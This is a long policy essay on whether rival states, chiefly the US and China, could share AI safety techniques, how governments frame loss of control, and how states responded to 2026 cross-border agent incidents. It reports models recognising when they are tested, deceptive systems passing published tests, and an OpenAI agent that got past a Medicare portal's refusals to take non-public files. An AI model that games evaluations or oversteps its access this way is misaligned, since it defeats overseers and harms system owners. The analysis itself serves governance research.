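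Ukraine offers some evidence that a lock can give outsiders time to negotiate when they believe it works. After the Soviet breakup, Russia still controlled the codes and the command system for the warheads left in Ukraine. Neither the Ukrainian government nor a thief could have used the long-range weapons at short notice, which made it easier for the United States and Russia to spend several years negotiating their removal. But both countries had other strong reasons to avoid force, and Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed the locks.

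## Which AI safety techniques rivals could share

The United States could tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links because the basic idea was simple and revealed little about its warheads. AI safety techniques are methods for making an AI system controllable, testing whether it is, or limiting the harm if it is not. They vary widely in how much they reveal. Some are little more than a list of questions to ask a model, while others come close to instructions for building a better one.

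Rendall and colleagues argue that since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, each has a reason to share the methods that prevent it. In their view, a country could make its rivals safer by publishing its own safety research, even if negotiations about everything else had failed. Publishing would also signal that the country didn't want a race. Joint research could raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

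The argument assumes that the technique works, that B will use it, and that A won't regret making B's AI better. It doesn't require A to trust B's intentions, or B to give anything in return.

### What each technique gives away

The table sorts five kinds of technique by what A would reveal if it shared them.

| Technique | What it does | What sharing it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Test what a system can do and how it behaves | Often little, but tests of weapons or hacking skills contain expert knowledge |
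| Incident reports | Describe what went wrong and how people contained it | Weak points in A's systems, and sometimes how capable they are |
| Verification tools | Let outsiders check a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Little if both sides agree beforehand what to check, more if inspectors enter the building |
| Interpretability | Examines the numbers inside a model to explain its behaviour | Little about the method, but a lot about any model that A uses to demonstrate it |
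| Alignment training | Trains a system to pursue the goals that people intended | Part of how A makes its best models |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to judge the risks of cooperation. Working together might speed up progress in the most advanced AI worldwide, or it might specifically help a rival. It might expose secrets about other sensitive technologies, for instance if two countries studied how AI could attack their power grids. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks.

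| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

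Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Infrastructure is shared computers and software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, though they don't advise against the other two. The ratings are their own judgements, and they leave the benefits of cooperating in each area for others to study.

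Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might similarly confirm how much computing power a rival had used without learning anything else about its model. A dishonest partner could build a backdoor into the verification system to fake compliance, but this would be harder if the designers published the code and paid outsiders to find its flaws.

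The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. Two rival governments could work together on a test for biased answers without much worry, but a good test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon draws on knowledge that neither wants to hand over.

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate interpretability or alignment training. By their criteria, interpretability methods look fairly easy to share, while alignment training looks hard to share because it is so close to the work of making models useful. Alignment training could reduce the danger of an accident most directly, but A has the strongest reasons to keep it secret. Protocols are easy to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, so they may do little for a developer that was already careful. Ding found a similar pattern with nuclear safety devices.

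### When a safety technique makes a rival stronger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of a safety technique that also improves performance. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This makes the model more likely to follow instructions and much more useful to customers. Evaluation methods can also improve performance, because testers who want to know the most a model can do look for instructions that bring out its best results. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in.

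Whether A should still share such a technique depends on how much it fears B's success. Suppose A would lose 100 from an accident and 40 if B's system worked as intended, because B would then be stronger. At an accident risk of 0.3, A's expected loss is 58. A technique that cut the risk to 0.1 would reduce that loss to 46, so A should share it even though B's success becomes more likely. But if the technique also made B's system so capable that A's loss from its success rose above about 53, A should keep it secret. If A thought B's success was as bad as an accident, it would have no reason to share anything.

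A can avoid some of this problem by choosing what to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly test the software that monitors AI systems and blocks dangerous actions, and so avoid the risks of testing the systems themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls such topics "areas of mutual interest" and points out that Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information although they compete for the same customers. The example is less encouraging about governments than about companies, because a government, unlike Airbus, may worry that its rival will use a safer technology to dominate it.

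### Whether the rival would use it

B might ignore the technique. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that countries that don't cooperate will rationally cut back on verification to keep up with each other's capabilities. Or B might adopt the technique and then develop AI faster, as in the race models where a lower accident risk tempts both countries to speed up.

Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that if one state finds a way to handle alignment and shares it, others are likely to adopt it. This is plausible for any technique that takes little time or money, because B would be among the first victims of an accident with its own AI. It is much less plausible for one that adds six months to a training run while a competitor is close behind. A can therefore encourage adoption by making its techniques cheap and fast to use.

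SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes a meeting at which a speaker said that Chinese developers had historically relied on foreign chips, models, and testing and evaluation methods. This suggests that people in China use tests published abroad, but it doesn't show whether anyone there has ever delayed a system because of a bad result.

A could also make it profitable for rivals to adopt safety techniques. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies admit companies to their markets only if they can show, with tamper-resistant records of which model ran and what it did, that their AI meets safety standards. This might work on a Chinese company that wants to sell abroad, but not on a secret government project, which has no customers.

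### When a technique may not work on stronger systems

Engineers can test a lock on the warhead it is meant to protect, but safety researchers can test a technique only on existing AI systems, and nobody can yet show that it will work on much stronger ones. Mathematical proof might eventually help, though according to Bucknall and colleagues, the methods for proving that software meets a specification are severely underdeveloped for language models and complex AI agents.

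Evaluations are already becoming less reliable because models notice when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model said it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. If A had already shared those tests with B, B might have taken a good score as evidence that a model was aligned.

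Rendall and colleagues worry that governments and companies will become complacent if alignment seems to work for a while. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which people have come to trust because it has not failed yet.

One reply is that A can publish the failures along with the technique. Testers who read Apollo's conclusion, for example, will know not to rely on a result of that kind. Researchers can also make tests harder to recognise and watch for suspicious behaviour during a test, and more people will find the remaining flaws if the method is public. Another reply is that B may be about to launch anyway, with no test or a worse one. An unreliable technique then does little harm, as long as B doesn't use it to excuse dropping other precautions. It does harm if B would have waited but decides to launch because of a reassuring result.

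### A published test for deceptive behaviour

Suppose A's researchers design a test in which a model gets an office task that it can't complete honestly. They compare what the model did with what it reports to its supervisor, repeat this in a thousand variations, and publish the whole test with scoring instructions.

B can now run the test in private on a system it has not released. Suppose B's engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the system would deceive them and escape their control. The test catches 80 per cent of such systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The risk falls to about 9 per cent if B's system passes and rises to about 77 per cent if it fails. In the earlier model with invented payoffs, B deploys at any risk below 50 per cent, so it would now launch after a pass and hold back after a failure. The test therefore protects both B and A, although it does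 not make the system itself safer.

B also learns which kinds of deception A's researchers worry about and probably which ones they have seen. B might train its system on the published questions, deliberately or by accident, and end up with one that passes the test without being any more honest.

A, however, learns nothing about B from publishing the test. It can run the test on models that B sells or gives away, but not on the one it fears. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B uses the test and acts on the result, and then sees B preparing to launch. A's estimate of the risk should fall only from 30 to about 21 per cent. B would have had a 31 per cent chance of holding back if it had used the test, so its preparations make it more likely that it skipped the test. The new estimate is still just above the 20 per cent at which A would permanently stop B in the earlier model, if A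 had no share in B's gains.

If B could prove that its system had passed, A's estimate would fall to 9 per cent. An announcement alone would be much weaker evidence, because a government that feared an attack might announce a pass whatever the result. This is a strong argument for developing verification tools alongside tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention audits whose reported results outsiders can verify, and early experiments with secure computing environments that keep the test data private.

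These figures hold only if a deceptive system can't tell when it is being tested. If half of the deceptive systems recognised the published test and behaved well, it would catch only 40 per cent of them, and even a proven pass would leave a risk of 22 per cent. Suppose B had started with an estimate of 60 per cent, which would have kept it from launching. If B believed that the test caught 80 per cent of deceptive systems, a pass would convince it that the risk had fallen to 25 per cent. B would then launch at a real risk of 50 per cent, and A could have helped to cause the accident it feared.

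A could publish the method and keep some of the questions secret, but B would then have to write its own questions or let A's testers in. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar recommendation by its Canadian counterpart. The Canadians would be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data and details of how to get round a model's safeguards, partly to keep test questions out of training data.

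### What rivals already share

American and Chinese researchers share research with each other mostly through ordinary scientific publication, and they also write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety, and that it remained so through 2022, the last year for which they have complete data. A large majority of American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

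Scientists also meet without their governments. Since 2023, prominent Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants at a later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. At the time, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that distrust between countries has politicised even subjects such as algorithmic transparency.

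The Singapore Consensus is the broadest of these efforts. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed that researchers should develop tests that still work on models that can recognize testing, common systems for reporting incidents, and hardware that lets states prove they are keeping a promise without exposing their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues would call most of this "coordination", meaning that each side pursues a shared goal on its own. They use "collaboration" for joint work, such as the tests that the American and British institutes ran together on an OpenAI model in 2024. Most of what the United States and China have done so far is coordination in this sense.

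China is not in the international network of AI safety institutes, which started in 2024. The network's members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network has dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of measurement and evaluation. China can still read much of what the network produces. AISI says that the network's first full guidance document includes advice on bringing out a model's best performance, the part of evaluation that Bucknall and colleagues thought most likely to help a rival.

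China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it mainly served to represent China in international discussions, including with other countries' institutes, and did not appear equipped to test the most advanced models itself. It might therefore have few test results of its own to contribute if it joined the network, although it links several Chinese institutions that do technical work.

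Some Chinese developers have published safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Bucknall and colleagues describe a separate set of Chinese commitments, organised by a government think tank and signed by 17 companies in the first round. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a more detailed framework, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits for dangers that include deception and self-replication.

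These documents could help A judge whether a Chinese laboratory worries about the same dangers as A's own developers. They are weaker evidence of what the laboratory would do if a promising system crossed a red line, because the commitments are voluntary. They also don't cover a secret government project.

Incident reports are harder to get. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that leading AI companies in the United States and China don't supply the information the two governments would need to warn each other. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, oversight of AI is split among several agencies, none of which specialises in AI safety.

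Even companies in the same country find it hard to examine each other's systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. Those models were already on sale, so the companies had less to hide than A and B would have with unreleased systems. Before the US and Chinese presidents met that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange could improve both countries' tests, but neither would have to disclose its own models' results to the other.

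## How governments describe loss of control, and what follows for doctrine

Governments that see loss of control as a shared danger have reason to exchange test methods. A government that sees it mainly as a danger that a careless rival might inflict on others has more reason to spy on or sabotage the rival's laboratories. Official statements give some evidence of which view a government holds, although governments also choose their words to suit voters, companies and allies.

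### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts emergency measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. A speaker names a threat and what needs protection from it, but the issue becomes securitized only if the audience agrees.

Suppose state A's science adviser tells the cabinet that state B's new AI may escape and destroy A, and asks for permission to sabotage B's data centres. The adviser is the speaker, B's AI is the threat, A is the thing to be protected, the cabinet is the audience, and the sabotage is the emergency measure. If the cabinet refuses, the adviser has tried to securitize B's AI and failed.

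Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka explain in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016) that whether something becomes a security issue depends on this agreement, not on any objective feature of the danger. The danger may still be real, but experts disagree so much about loss of control that the evidence alone is unlikely to determine what a government does.

Scholars have no reliable test for whether an audience has agreed. Some look for a change in policy, but policies often change gradually. A speaker may also face several audiences, and not all of them matter equally. Balzacq and colleagues cite Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. A covert cyberattack might need the consent of only a few ministers and officials, who would have little reason to explain themselves in public. Public statements are therefore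 better evidence about open war than about sabotage.

### Why great powers rarely put humanity first

In macrosecuritization, the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver introduced the idea in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) to fill a gap in their own theory, which had mostly dealt with states that present each other as threats. States do this easily, but a speaker who warns of a danger to the whole world struggles to find an audience.

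The memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces the abstracts of work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states so often fail to take extraordinary action to protect humanity. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears counted only the United States, China and Russia as great powers, because he reserved the term for states whose capabilities could threaten humanity's survival. If their leaders think mainly about their own nations, they fear each other more than the common danger.

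According to Sears, three conditions influence which way leaders think: how stable the balance of power is, how much power domestic interest groups have over the government's audiences, and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat. All three look unfavourable for AI. Many people expect AI to upset the balance between the United States and China. The companies that know most about the danger also make money by building the systems. Leaders disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, let alone whether it might escape human control.

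Sears's cases were the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and he died before the first international summit on AI safety. The Convention shows that great powers can renounce a whole class of weapons, at least on paper, but the United States had already given up its biological weapons, for which it saw little military use, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme. A government would find it much harder to give up advanced AI.

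Matthew Rendall built on Sears's work in a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, which he summarises in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. President Truman was only half persuaded by calls for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around the weapons, and getting rid of them had become costly and difficult.

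Rendall adds that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. The chance of disaster in any one year may be fairly low, so each generation can enjoy the benefits and leave most of the risk to its successors. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war was quite likely to kill them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. Uchaev and Kvartalnov reach a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons and climate change in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), writing that policymakers are inclined to "eternalize" global existential threats.

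Many writers expect AI to be different, because they think the danger would pass once somebody built a superintelligence that people could control. Rendall doubts this, because making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and a solution that works for one system may fail for the next. If each new generation of systems carried a 3 per cent chance of disaster, a government might accept that risk every time, even though the chance of at least one disaster over 20 generations would be about 46 per cent.

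Dividing the risk like this would also make preventive action less likely. In the earlier model, if A has no share in B's gains, it stops B for good only when the accident risk exceeds 20 per cent. If every launch carried a 3 per cent risk, A would never attack, and it would have hardly any more reason to accept limits on its own AI.

### From a shared danger to a dangerous rival

Governments can describe the risk of losing control of AI in two ways. In the shared-danger framing, uncontrolled AI threatens everyone, whoever builds it. A government that takes this view accepts that its own laboratories could cause the disaster, which gives it a reason to support limits that bind both sides. In the rival-danger framing, the threat is to "us" from the rival's uncontrolled AI. A government that describes the risk this way leaves out its own laboratories and has a reason to consider spying, sabotage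 or attack.

A government can move from the shared-danger framing to the rival-danger framing without changing its mind about AI, if it concludes that the rival will not accept limits on AI. Bertrand Russell made the same shift on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. He wanted international control of atomic energy for humanity's sake, and he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. He later said he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but that you cannot threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

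Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb forbidden data centres is similar, though his halt would also bind the countries enforcing it. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that people who uncritically apply security thinking to humanity's survival may end up endorsing surveillance of the whole planet and "pre-emptive global micro-policing". The shared-danger framing therefore favours joint restraint only while the other side cooperates. If cooperation ends, a government that claims to be saving humanity may feel entitled to do more than one defending its borders.

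The fear of an accident can also become a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of its rivals, partly so that it could use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that the American government would care about safety once it had the lead. If, as his argument implies, only a country with a comfortable lead can take the time to be careful, then a rival that is catching up makes everyone less safe, and someone who believes this may want to slow that rival down by force.

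People who worry about loss of control often have to describe it in national terms to be heard. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, stressed "protecting the presidency from loss of control" and asked for mandatory off-switches. Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that efforts to protect humanity can succeed only if states see them as part of their own national security.

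People can discuss loss of control in national terms without treating it as a danger from a rival's AI. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wanted off-switches on American systems to protect the American government. Whether a government that warns about uncontrolled AI still counts its own AI as part of the danger matters more than whether it uses national terms.

### What official texts say

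The table sorts some of the main public texts by whose AI they describe as a control problem, whom they are meant to protect, and what they propose.

| Text | Whose AI is hard to control? | Who needs protection? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Any developer's most advanced AI | Everyone | Joint research and voluntary cooperation |
| Biden's executive order on AI (2023, revoked in 2025) | Models built by American companies | The United States | Companies report their tests to the government |
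| America's AI Action Plan (2025) | Advanced AI in general, as a technical problem | The United States | Faster development, with some research on control |
| White House Accord (2026) | The signatories' own models | "The American people and the world" | Voluntary controls and audits |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Any developer's | The public, and humanity in general | Technical safeguards, standards and cooperation |
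| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The most capable models on the EU market | People in the EU | Developers assess and reduce the risk |

These texts treat loss of control as a problem for all developers or for the companies they regulate. None of them presents it as a danger posed by a rival's AI in particular. When American texts describe a rival as a threat, the threat is its power, its spies or its hackers.

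The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest example of the shared-danger framing. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned "unintended issues of control" as well as deliberate misuse. But they proposed no emergency measures, so they described a danger to humanity without securitizing it. The mood had changed by February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

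President Biden's order went further than the Declaration but applied only in the United States. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their most powerful models, and it listed among the dangers that a model might use deception to evade human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Later American texts emphasize the power-shift motive much more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Plan also calls for research into how to understand and control AI systems, partly because the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems that behave unpredictably. An executive order of June 2026, quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), aims to protect computer systems from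 "external threats" and American inventions from theft by adversaries. The passage EY quotes is about the loss to the United States, not the risk that an adversary may lose control of a stolen American model.

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will continue to. They also cite a *New York Times* report from September 2026 in which he says that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. A government that holds this view has little reason to attack China over a possible accident, because it doesn't regard accidents as the main danger.

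The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, treats loss of control more seriously. The signatories promise to monitor their models' alignment and to make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company would have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", though it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft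 and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

The Accord does not threaten anyone else's AI, but a Chinese analyst could cite it as evidence that American companies are not sure they can control their models and that their government will not force them to. The same admission could reassure an analyst who took the audits seriously.

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Until there is a narrower definition, the term could cover an ordinary chatbot. If an American official threatened to stop a rival's "uncontrolled super intelligence", the rival would not know how advanced a system had to be for the threat to apply.

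Chinese texts discuss loss of control more openly than most American ones. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. At Davos in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot safely accelerate without being sure the brakes work. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

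However, "controllable" can have other meanings in Chinese official language, including independence from foreign suppliers and the state's ability to supervise a system's output. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks developers to keep AI under human control, but it also condemns "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. China was already subject to American chip restrictions, so it had a selfish reason to prefer cooperation to coercion. Its position might change if it led in AI development and thought an American laboratory was about to lose control of its AI.

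British and European officials have mostly treated loss of control as a subject for testing and regulation. A 2023 British government discussion paper covered both AI systems that seek influence and people who gradually hand over too many decisions. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but it continued to study loss of control.

The EU's Code of Practice lists four major risks that developers must assess: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code can apply to a Chinese or American model, but only if the developer offers it in the EU. The strongest response under the EU's AI Act is to fine the developer or take the model off the market. Neither measure would stop a foreign laboratory from running the model at home.

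### Whether any of this amounts to a doctrine

A doctrine of preventive action against AI accidents would have to identify a foreign system as the threat and specify when force is justified. None of the texts above does so. MAIM comes close, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not speak for a government. The texts mostly concern industrial policy and regulation, and governments may keep more specific plans secret.

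Military statements about uncontrolled AI can concern a state's own systems rather than a rival's. In an American-led declaration of 2023, states agreed that they should be able to switch off their military AI systems if these behaved in unintended ways. This is evidence that armed forces take malfunctions seriously, but it isn't about attacking a rival's laboratory.

The AI Action Plan asks American agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. Analysts could use this intelligence to look for signs that a rival is losing control of its AI or to find out how far ahead the rival is, so the request does not show which of these the United States fears.

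Governments sometimes announce a preventive policy before they act on it. In September 2002, the Bush administration declared that the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", and it invaded Iraq six months later. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and only then announced that it would not let hostile neighbours acquire weapons of mass destruction. A change in A's public language could therefore give B some warning, but the absence of such a change would not prove that B was safe.

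### Whether rhetoric creates the race

If the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, each has more reason to expect the other to be careless. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that they are racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

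Some of these people probably believe what they say, and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and have a financial interest in the outcome. In August 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended in 2024 that the government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

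Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to do this.

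Some evidence suggests that China is trying to build superintelligence first. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company wants to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 about growing talk of superintelligence in China. Government secrecy could also hide a more ambitious effort. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of a state's intentions, and a country can compete hard in chips and robots without trying to build superintelligence first.

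A false claim that countries are racing can become true if a government believes it. In the game that Abraham and colleagues devised, with the payoffs used earlier and a shared cost of 30, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its rival will be careful too. An American government that put this chance at 75 per cent would be careful. If lobbyists persuaded it that the chance was only 50 per cent, it would accelerate. China would then have a reason to accelerate too, and the lobbyists would seem to have been right. With a shared cost of 10, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other, so the lobbyists would make no difference.

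Talk of winning an AI race can also strengthen the loss-of-control motive in the country that hears it. When an American president promises to win and to remove regulatory barriers, he may want to impress voters or discourage competitors, but Chinese officials who worry about accidents hear a promise to go faster with fewer checks. If the United States wanted to calm that fear, it would do better to publish what its laboratories do when a system fails a safety test.

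### Clark's dilemma

Jack Clark sees a dilemma in RAND's work, because teaching leaders how powerful AI could be may make them more willing to attack a rival. He quotes RAND's description of leaders who might "roll the iron dice" because they expect to be at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and think they can avoid a general war.

Clark and RAND write about belief in AI's power, but advisers face a similar problem when they warn about loss of control. The warning may make a leader more careful at home and also more willing to strike abroad. Which effect is stronger depends on who hears the warning and how much of it they believe.

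In the earlier model, B stops voluntarily if it puts the accident risk above 0.50. A, which has no share in B's gains, attacks if it puts the risk above 0.20. The table shows what happens as both governments become more worried.

| Accident risk that both governments believe in | What B does | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Deploys | Leaves B alone |
| 0.30 | Deploys | Attacks |
| 0.60 | Holds back | Has no reason to attack |

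Partly convincing both governments of the risk is therefore worse for peace than leaving them unworried or convincing them fully. This does not mean advisers should keep quiet, because an unworried B would still deploy the system, and the real risk may be much higher than 0.10. If only B's government believed the risk was 0.60, it would hold back without any threat from A, but if only A's government believed it, A would attack.

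An adviser should therefore talk first about the systems that the leader's own country is building. American officials can do more about American laboratories than Chinese ones, and a warning about a foreign system may lead them to consider military action before safer options. This advice is less reliable during a race. If B feared losing ground by waiting, it might deploy even at a risk of 0.60, and if both sides believed the risk was that high, an attack would follow. Advisers would then have to reduce the pressure to race as well as explain the danger.

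### How a government could word its policy

Suppose A announces a policy of treating any foreign AI system that is about to escape control as an attack on A. This policy would apply the rival-danger framing and give B a strong reason to hide a failed safety test. Other governments could also use the same rule against A's laboratories.

A could instead promise to report its own failures, help any state that reports a loss of control, and attack a system in B only if B asks it to or the system is already doing serious damage in other countries. B would have less to fear from admitting a problem, and A could make the promise without deciding whether it trusted B's engineers. But if A believed a single escape could cause human extinction, acting only after serious damage had begun would be too late, and B would have reason to doubt A's promise.

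## How states reacted when AI agents crossed borders in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into computers without authorisation from their American developers. One agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and a group of agents took over a website in Germany. For the first time, governments had to respond to another country's AI acting without authorisation. The incidents look like deviations, the mildest grade of loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the damage was limited and people could contain it.

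### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, ran a portal where researchers could look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent got into the portal. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

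Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the Medicare web portal had clearly been telling OpenAI's agent "no". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, compared the agent's behaviour to scaling a fence. OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

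The Australian government took three months to learn of the breach. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of agent runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator or Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September, nine days after the email. According to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

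OpenAI was to blame for most of the delay, and the government for the last nine days. An earlier warning from the company would have helped less than it should have, because it would have gone to the same government inbox.

### What Australia demanded

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also there, of his "extreme concern" by phone. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint that the only notification had been an email to a public mailbox.

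His government set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI, and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. An inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. The government also closed the portal and moved its data to a more secure system. The incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

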